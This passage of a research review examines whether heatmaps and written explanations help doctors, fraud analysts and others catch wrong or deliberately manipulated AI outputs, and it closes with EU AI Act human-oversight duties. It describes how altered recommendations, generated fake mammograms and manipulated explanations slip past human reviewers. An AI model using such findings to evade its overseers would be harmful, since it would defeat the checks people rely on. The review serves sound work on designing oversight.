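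We cannot tell from this experiment how reliable a mismatch is as a warning, because Morrison and colleagues showed mismatched pictures equally often with right and wrong labels, which may not reflect how often they occur in normal use. Other participants saw a written description instead, such as "a small bird with a white belly and a grey head". Among experts who had been right on their own, 49% resisted a wrong label when the description fitted the species on the label and 40% when it did not, but the difference was not significant. Whether the wording was confident ("definitely") or cautious ("might be") also made no significant difference.

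False statements in written reasons generally seem to be a weak warning. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which were always correct, and the reasons for them. Incorrect reasons described features of a style other than the labelled one, but left out claims that participants could see were false by looking at the photograph. Participants could open a guide to the three styles to check the reasons.

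| | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at any point | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Label only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Label and correct reason | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Label and incorrect reason | 86.0% | 63.3% |

People shown incorrect reasons were significantly less accurate than people shown correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than people shown only the label. So most people shown incorrect reasons accepted the label even though the reason beside it described another style. They were right to accept it, since the labels were always correct, but this suggests that a reason that contradicts the label often doesn't stop people from accepting it.

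Spitzer and colleagues also report a "misinformation effect" on what people learned, but the evidence for it is mixed. Participants who had seen incorrect reasons did not score significantly lower when they later classified buildings alone. However, they described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only labels (55% against 62% on a scoring scale), which could make it harder to catch a mistake later.

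Cabitza and Natali (2024) likewise paired correct advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles and found that the explanations influenced people. They call this an "XAI halo effect", where XAI stands for explainable AI. But poor explanations do not always persuade people. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when its advice came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none.

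A bad explanation can also make people reject a correct output. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes an experiment in which people inspected chocolates with an AI that highlighted faults. The highlights did harm only when the AI correctly reported a fault but highlighted the wrong place. Participants apparently looked there, saw nothing wrong and concluded that the chocolate was fine, but a misplaced highlight doesn't necessarily mean that the output is wrong.

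Most of these experiments compare correct explanations with plainly incorrect ones. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that such comparisons do not establish how people's understanding changes as an explanation becomes gradually less faithful to the model. This matters because a real heatmap or written reason may be only partly wrong.

### What a plausible explanation shows

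If a plausible explanation is faithful, it shows that the model found support for its output in features that a person would also consider relevant. This is useful evidence against mistakes caused by irrelevant features such as snow, captions or hospital tags. It does not show that the support is genuine or stronger than the support for another answer. The heatmap on a collie's face and the three pictures of the wrong bird are plausible in this sense.

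An implausible explanation gives an operator reason to check the output, but rarely enough reason to reject it. The model may have reached a right answer in a dubious way, as with the gendered words, or the explanation itself may be faulty, as with the chocolates. The operator can find out whether the output is right only by checking the photograph or the text.

A normal-looking explanation is even weaker evidence that the output is correct when someone may have interfered. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that people generally failed to notice when explanations had been deliberately altered. Even if odd explanations were a good sign of a system's ordinary mistakes, an operator could not assume that they would accompany manipulated outputs.

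## Whether professional training protects operators

The expert birdwatchers in Morrison and colleagues' experiment could learn from mismatched pictures because they recognised the birds in them. Doctors and other professionals know their fields just as well, so they might catch wrong outputs that lay people accept, or notice when an explanation makes no sense. Most of the direct evidence on working professionals comes from medicine.

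### Experience and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

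| Mammograms rated correctly | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. When it was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, chose the wrong category more than half the time. The radiologists did not read the same mammograms unaided, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

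These figures come from radiologists who had an explanation available, so they don't measure the problem without one. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) includes pictures of the interface, which displayed a heatmap that readers could turn off. Every group had the heatmap available, so the study cannot show whether it helped or did harm, but radiologists followed a great deal of wrong advice even with it available.

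Very experienced readers seemed unaffected by false AI findings in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms in brain scans, once without AI and once with it. On some healthy scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that false AI findings don't affect experts.

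Experienced mammogram readers, too, detected far fewer cancers when a commercial AI missed them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment from July 2026 in which ten readers examined 60 cases, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract on the study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers worked for the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less intently at the cancers the AI missed, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 when unaided.

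False marks had no such effect. When the AI marked something suspicious in a healthy patient, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% unaided. A mark shows the reader where to check, but when the AI misses a cancer, it has nothing to highlight. The same is true when the output is "no threat found".

### Heatmaps that revealed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues directly tested whether heatmaps help clinicians reject a flawed model's advice. Their experiment appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's test results and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure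 or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

Each clinician was to assess two patients unaided and then six with an AI's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from deliberately biased models for the other three. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

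The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the illness. The model that relied on age highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. If highlighting irrelevant areas alerts people to mistakes, these heatmaps should have done so.

| | Accuracy | Change from unaided (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
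| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

(The accuracies with AI follow from the published changes.)

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have done nothing or undone more than half of the damage, but they did not undo all of it. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that the loss of accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

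Jabbour told the same outlet that the team had considered the heatmaps obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. They did not, perhaps partly because few of them knew what to look for. Nearly 67% were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. A clinician who has never heard of a model diagnosing pneumonia from a patient's age may mistake a highlighted collarbone for a harmless flaw in the picture.

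The participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study were also not radiologists, who might have used the heatmaps better, and their median age was only 34. Teaching clinicians about bias might help, but when Adebayo and colleagues warned people about possible giveaway signals, heatmaps still did not lead them to reject the flawed model. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) recommends that trainees treat a heatmap as a prompt to look again and never as reassurance. This advice is sensible, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether clinicians who had received it would do better.

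### Heatmaps and written reasons

Jabbour's team suggested that written descriptions might convey a model's reasoning better than images. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared the two. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written reason, and with both.

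The same classifier produced every finding, though participants believed they were working with four different AI models. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. The written reasons came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they read much like a radiologist's writing.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. This differs from whether the finding was correct, because an explanation may, for example, describe a real shadow but attribute it to the wrong disease.

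Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. When the AI's finding was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written reasons alone than with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The most harmful combination was a wrong finding with a comparatively correct written reason, which made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were with no explanation.

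Written reasons seem to have made participants more likely to agree with findings in general. They agreed with 67.3% of the findings that came with a written reason alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of explanation. This helped them when the finding was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, they were 6.6 points more accurate with written reasons than with heatmaps.

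When right findings came with good explanations and wrong findings with poor ones, heatmaps and written reasons together gave the best results, and participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with the finding alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the finding, explanations tended to do harm, and heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

The experiment is more encouraging than Jabbour's in that wrong findings generally came with less correct explanations, and people with medical training could make some use of the difference. But the researchers picked cases to spread the ratings evenly, so normal use could produce more or fewer mismatches. A manipulated output would do the most damage if its explanation were largely correct, because that combination misled these doctors and students.

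On average, the doctors also ranked the model with written reasons first of the four and the model with heatmaps last. They judged the heatmap model to be 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors could therefore choose the one most likely to make them accept a wrong finding.

### Unsafe treatment advice

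Doctors choosing a treatment often have no agreed right answer to compare with the advice they get. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. For each patient, they saw either no advice, the doses their peers had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with a list of the features that had counted most.

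The AI's advice changed the doses considerably, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The average fluid dose shifted by 90 millilitres an hour with the plain suggestion and by 85 with the explained one, compared with doctors who saw no advice. This counts against the claim that explanations always make people accept more of an AI's advice. The researchers suggest that the plain advice may already have had as much influence as it could, or that a bare list of features was not persuasive. Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

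Because there was no correct dose, the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped doctors tell good advice from bad. A second experiment by the same group, reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), included clearly dangerous advice. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. They first prescribed doses on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation with four explanations on a screen and could keep or change their prescriptions. In two of the six scenarios, the AI recommended an extreme overdose or underdose.

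The case for explanations assumes that doctors will reject unsafe advice because they read the explanation and find something wrong with it. The doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, and they looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations against 704. But almost all of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Fixations on each explanation rose only from 75 to 94. This increase was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a real difference.

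A larger problem with the design is that the explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could not have helped doctors tell the two apart. The experiment shows that doctors can reject extreme advice by looking at the dose itself, but not whether a more revealing explanation would have helped with subtler errors.

Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations from a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs. In another experiment they cite, advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. If doctors behave the same way, they could read a faulty explanation and still accept the advice.

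In the group's first experiment, how useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. In the second, it did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations.

A larger experiment on sepsis provides stronger support for professional judgement. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared an AI's recommendations with the treatment 6,928 patients had received. The AI improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 US critical care physicians to make six complex decisions with the AI's help.

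Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Following the AI every time would have produced it in only 31.8%, so they did not just defer to the AI. Physicians given less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions, so leaving more of the reasoning to the doctor did not improve the results. However, such poor advice is easy to outperform, and the physicians still missed the best treatment in more than four decisions out of ten.

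### Results in favour of heatmaps

The strongest result in favour of heatmaps comes from an experiment in which researchers secretly altered the AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart: unaided, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps. In 30% of the cases, the researchers shifted the recommendation by one category, making it wrong but not obviously so. The radiologists saw some recommendations before making their own decision and others after.

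| Altered advice that misled the radiologist | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice shown after the radiologist decided | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps roughly halved the number of times that altered advice misled the radiologists. The least experienced readers benefited most. When they saw the advice first, it misled them in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. On cases with unaltered advice, the radiologists were more accurate with the AI and heatmaps (90.1%) than unaided (86.2%), so they had probably not become suspicious of all the advice.

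That is a large effect on outputs that someone had deliberately made wrong. But there were only two radiologists at each level of experience, and everyone used the heatmaps last. By then, they had read every mammogram twice and practised with the AI for a whole session, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers' statistical model also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts. When the advice came first, the model estimates a 44% reduction in the odds of following altered advice, while the counts in the table imply 62%.

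What was altered also matters. The researchers changed the recommendation but not the mammogram. If the heatmap still reflected the model's original reading, the radiologists could compare it with the altered recommendation and see that the two did not match. Someone who alters the image may change the heatmap and the recommendation together.

Other studies found small benefits or none. In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues on melanoma diagnosis, explanations did not make dermatologists more accurate than plain AI advice. In a later experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the second increase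 was not significant.

Like the earlier gains in overall accuracy, these results don't show whether the explanations helped anyone reject a wrong output. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped clinicians, but all of the AI's advice in that study was correct, so there were no wrong outputs to reject.

The imaging review covers 51 studies and rates only eight of them as having a low risk of bias. The neurosurgeon experiment is one of the eight. Another compared LIME and a second attribution method with counterfactual explanations, which show how the image would have to differ for the AI to give another answer. Its 118 participants, who were not experts, understood the counterfactuals better, trusted them more and found them more satisfying. In a third study, 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM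 heatmaps highly for clarity and trust in a survey that did not test their decisions.

### Images that mislead the expert too

A radiologist who looks carefully enough at an adversarial image can still reject the AI's output, but looking carefully does not protect against other manipulated images.

Health Imaging's *Staged cyberattack altering mammography images deceives both AI and radiologists* describes a study in which University of Pittsburgh researchers used a generative model to make some mammograms falsely show signs of cancer and others falsely appear healthy. The manipulated images led an AI to a wrong answer in 69.1% of cases. Five breast-imaging radiologists then tried to tell the real images from the manipulated ones, and their accuracy ranged from 29% to 71%.

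Knowing what cancer looks like helps the radiologist little here, because the false tumour looks like a real one. A heatmap could make matters worse. If it correctly highlighted the false tumour, the AI's finding, the heatmap and the image would all agree. To catch the manipulation, the radiologist has to compare the image with something outside it, such as an earlier scan of the same patient or a record of where the file came from.

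### Professionals outside medicine

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in another field, recruitment, with 1,403 people in total. Participants read 16 résumés and decided whether each applicant met the criteria for a management job at a car company. The advice they received was right about 75% of the time.

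The first two experiments used no explanations and compared students with employees in human resources. Both groups made about 68% of their decisions correctly without advice. With wrong advice, from an AI or a supposed colleague, the students' accuracy fell to 58% and the employees' to 56%. Professional experience gave no visible protection, but the employees had worked in the field for only about three years on average, and just 54.5% worked in recruitment.

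The other three experiments tested explanations, but only with students. In two, a heatmap coloured the résumé words that had supposedly counted most. In the last, bar charts showed how fully the applicant met each criterion.

| Correct decisions, without → with explanations | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, one minute per résumé | 59% → 65% | 81% → 80% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 67% → 60% | 77% → 80% |
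| Bar charts | 64% → 65% | 78% → 80% |

(The percentages are calculated from the published regression coefficients.)

Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the three. The heatmap seemed to help a little against wrong advice when there was a time limit and to do harm when there wasn't, but this difference looks more like chance than a real pattern.

Participants who received wrong advice felt more confident in their decisions with the bar charts than without them, and were hardly more accurate. The charts' failure is more surprising because they should have made checking easy. If every bar is green and the AI still calls the applicant unsuitable, the advice is probably wrong. Recruiters who screen résumés every day might have used the charts better, but Cecil and colleagues did not show the charts to recruiters.

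*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the study in which explanations drew people's eyes away from the shift plan, tested people who know the job. Each explanation was only a short phrase, such as "reduction of overstaffing", naming the main improvement the suggested change would bring. The study also found that participants often misread the uncertainty ranges around the AI's forecasts, and that these ranges made them less confident in their decisions. People who understand staffing may still need training to read an AI's display.

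Experiments on résumés, shift plans and X-rays are thin evidence about security analysts, fraud investigators, content moderators and sonar operators. Patients seldom try to deceive a radiologist's AI, but fraudsters and intruders have good reason to deceive the AI that screens them. Radiologists also have an image of the patient, while an analyst may have only a log entry and the AI's account of it. A sonar operator may have to decide within moments. The medical results make it unsafe to assume that training alone would protect these operators, but they do not show how often the operators would accept manipulated outputs, or whether explanations would change that.

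## Whether laboratory results hold at work

Two studies tested explanations on the same three professional fraud analysts and reached different conclusions. The analysts reviewed past payments to a large online retailer. They saw a risk score from the retailer's own model and, in some conditions, the features that contributed most to the score. In the first study, Jesus and colleagues' *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), half the payments were fraudulent and the researchers measured accuracy. Analysts were less accurate when they saw the score, and adding explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy.

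*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the job. It kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague. It also measured the revenue that mistakes would cost, counting a missed fraud as more expensive than a blocked sale.

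| Analysts saw | Fraud caught | Honest payments flagged | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Also TreeSHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Also TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Also LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 |
| Also random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 |

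(TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter is another attribution method.)

This time, explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly improve their decisions. The analysts caught about ten percentage points less fraud with each real explanation than with the score alone. The drop could be due to chance, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds, or to the order of the conditions, because the analysts always worked with the score alone first. They still felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

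Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we cannot tell which change removed the earlier benefit. Neither study covered the outputs that a fraudster would most want to manipulate. The retailer automatically approved the 82% of payments with low scores, and analysts mostly saw those with middling scores. Analysts would therefore usually not see a fraudulent payment that the model scored as safe, or any explanation of its score.

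### Rare errors

In both experiments with adversarial images, about two thirds of the model's labels were wrong. Operators usually see far fewer mistakes, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells without AI. When one cell in ten was cancerous, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

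Security analysts know that attackers exist, unlike Nguyen and colleagues' participants, who did not know that anyone had altered the photographs, but that knowledge may not be enough. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 students handled 300 emails. The students knew that the study was about phishing, but not how many of the emails were malicious. They were worse at detecting attacks when only 1% of the emails were malicious than when attacks were more common.

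The pattern of errors also matters. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 lay people judge from symptoms whether patients in Europe had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with AI advice. Each person judged 60 cases with each of two AI tools, both of which were wrong in half the cases. One tool was trained on balanced data, while the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and often suggested dengue, which participants knew was very rare in Europe.

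| | Balanced tool | Tool biased towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their own right answer when the advice was wrong | 58% | 75% |
| Gave up their own wrong answer when the advice was right | 55% | 12% |

With the biased tool, participants resisted more of the wrong advice but also ignored most of the right advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the tool. But the bias also affected participants' own judgement, since they became more likely over the trials to choose dengue even before they saw the advice. A study can therefore overstate how well people resist wrong advice if its errors follow an obvious pattern, which an attacker has good reason to avoid.

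### Feedback, stakes and time pressure

Operators may never find out which wrong outputs they accepted. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a similar situation with 36 programmers, who each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, even though the instructions warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. When they missed a defect, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

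After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, although practice may explain part of the improvement. Seeing the agent fail also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are very small, but if caution does fade this quickly, it may not last at work, where an operator may see hundreds of correct outputs between two wrong ones.

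Feedback can also make an experiment less realistic. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Participants received feedback only on a separate set of images mixed in with these. When half of that set was cancerous instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Similarly, an experiment that gives feedback on many wrong outputs may teach people to reject more than they would at work.

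Few experiments vary the stakes or the time available. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result. A busy operator may have less time than a participant but more reason to avoid mistakes, and we don't know which difference matters more. Even the fraud analysts were judging old payments, so their mistakes cost nobody any money.

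### Long series of cases

Most experiments on overreliance ask people to judge 20 to 50 cases in a row. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested whether such long series make people accept more wrong outputs. They asked 47 people to identify the professions in 50 short biographies, with or without LIME highlights. The AI was wrong once in every block of five. Some participants completed all ten blocks in one session, while others took breaks of at least an hour between blocks.

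Overreliance generally increased during the series, by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points between the first block and the last. In the single session, the time people spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. This fits with people putting in less effort as the series went on, but they may also have come to trust the AI more.

Breaks did not clearly reduce overreliance, though they should have if fatigue was the cause. Participants found the ten sessions annoying, so the breaks may not have refreshed them. In the group with breaks, overreliance rose for people who saw highlights and fell slightly for people who did not. Zhang, Tong and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this because the groups were small.

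If long series of decisions do encourage overreliance, experiments may exaggerate the problem for a doctor who consults an AI a few times a day and understate it for a content moderator who reviews hundreds of outputs in a shift. Raees and Papangelis note that research has barely examined how reliance changes over time. Lay users or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments in their review, and seven experiments simulated the AI.

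### Different measures of reliance

Experiments are also hard to compare because some researchers use the broad definition of overreliance and others use the narrow one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the broad definition (which the reviewers call the traditional view) and ten use the narrow one (the appropriateness view). The other two take what they call a dominance view and assess whether the AI's influence improved or harmed the decision.

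Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers. Working alone, a person would have been right in 60 of these cases and made the same mistake as the AI in the other 40. After seeing the AI's answers, the person accepts 15 of the 60 and 38 of the 40. The traditional view counts every wrong answer the person accepts, so overreliance is 53% (53 of 100). The appropriateness view considers only the cases the person would have gotten right alone, so overreliance is 25% (15 of 60). The difference matters for manipulated outputs because, when a false scan would fool the radiologist even without the AI, accepting the AI's wrong answer counts as overreliance only in the traditional view.

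In 20 of the 22 studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. This may make them think harder than an operator who sees the output immediately.

Even a precise count of accepted errors does not prove that people judged badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast is bad, for example, has not made a mistake if it stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. That requires knowing how likely each outcome is and how the researchers will score their answers.

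Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, and found that only 10 had given participants enough information to support the claim. If participants don't know that most of the labels they see are wrong, accepting a plausible one may be a sensible bet, so the experiment can't show that they should have known better.

### When heatmaps would be worth showing

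The error rate also determines whether an explanation does more good than harm. In Folke and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps improved predictions by about 23 percentage points for adversarial images and worsened them by about 2.6 points for correctly classified ones. Suppose that an operator rejects an output whenever a participant would have predicted a mistake, and that all wrong outputs are adversarial. Heatmaps then reduce the total cost of mistakes if

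$$p \times k \times 0.230 > (1-p)\times 0.026$$

Here *p* is the share of outputs that are adversarial errors, and *k* is the cost of missing one divided by the cost of a false alarm. Solving for *p* gives the lowest share at which heatmaps break even:

$$p^* = \frac{0.026}{0.026 + 0.230\,k}$$

| Cost of a missed manipulation, relative to a false alarm | Heatmaps pay above this share of adversarial errors |
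|---|---|
| Equal | 10.2% |
| 3.75 times | 2.9% |
| 10 times | 1.1% |
| 100 times | 0.11% |

The ratio of 3.75 comes from the fraud study. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment and a wrongly blocked payment costs 0.8 times its value.

The thresholds are illustrative, because the figures behind them come from a prediction task in which people could not see the network's label. Yang and colleagues' follow-up found smaller effects (a gain of 14 points and a loss of 3), which raise the threshold to about 18% if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

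The formula also uses the same 23-point gain when errors are rare, but people who see one mistake in a hundred outputs may pay less attention to an odd heatmap. Explanations also take time to read. If a missed manipulation is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the time spent reading each heatmap is 1% as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises from 1.1% to about 1.5%.

### The missing experiment

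*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) called for research on how analysts use explanations when someone may have manipulated the images or the explanations. A direct test would use trained operators and cases from their own work, with manipulated outputs at a realistic rate. Researchers would randomly assign operators to see either an explanation or only the output and its confidence score. They would record how often operators rejected manipulated outputs, ordinary mistakes and correct outputs, and how long each decision took.

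Operators should know what they would know at work, which may be that manipulation is possible but not when to expect it. They should receive only the feedback their job normally provides. A third group could see explanations with random content, like those in the fraud study, to test whether simply having something extra to read changes decisions. Researchers could avoid harming anyone by using copies of past cases, although this would lower the stakes.

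The experiment would have to be large. Without written reasons, Mishra and colleagues' participants overrode 40% of wrong advice on car prices, which makes 40% a reasonable starting point. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 40% to 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If every decision is independent, the number of manipulated outputs each group must judge is roughly

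$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.5-0.4)^2}\approx 384$$

A slightly more exact formula gives 388. Each condition in the fraud study had about 75 frauds, so the study could reliably detect only differences of more than 20 percentage points.

Decisions by the same operator are correlated, because some people are consistently more suspicious than others. If each operator judges *m* manipulated outputs, researchers must multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are. The next table assumes that ρ is 0.1, that 1% of outputs are manipulated and that each review takes 51 seconds, the fraud analysts' average with the score alone.

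| Manipulated outputs per operator | Operators per group | Outputs each operator reviews | Hours of work each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110 | 500 | 7 |
| 10 | 75 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 20 | 57 | 2,000 | 28 |
| 40 | 48 | 4,000 | 57 |

Each additional case per operator helps less than the one before. With ρ at 0.1, each group needs at least 39 operators, however many cases each one handles. The experiment could use fewer people if each operator worked both with and without explanations, in random order, but habits from one condition might carry over into the other.

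Researchers could also shorten the experiment by making manipulated outputs more common. If 10% of outputs were manipulated, an operator would see 20 of them in under three hours. But operators would then probably catch a larger share than they would at work. Researchers could measure this difference by testing separate groups at 1% and 10%.

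## What this means for people who oversee deployed models

Organisations have to decide how people will supervise their models without waiting for an experiment of that size. In the European Union, the law settles part of the question. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some of those used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

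- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, for example by taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system

Much of the Act already applies, but the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* sets a later start for the section containing Article 14. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives that start date as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

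Article 14 does not explicitly require an explanation for every output. An explanation may help operators interpret an output, but it doesn't make them aware of automation bias, and it adds to that bias if it leads them to accept more outputs whether or not they are manipulated. An override button is also of little use to operators who can't tell which outputs to override.

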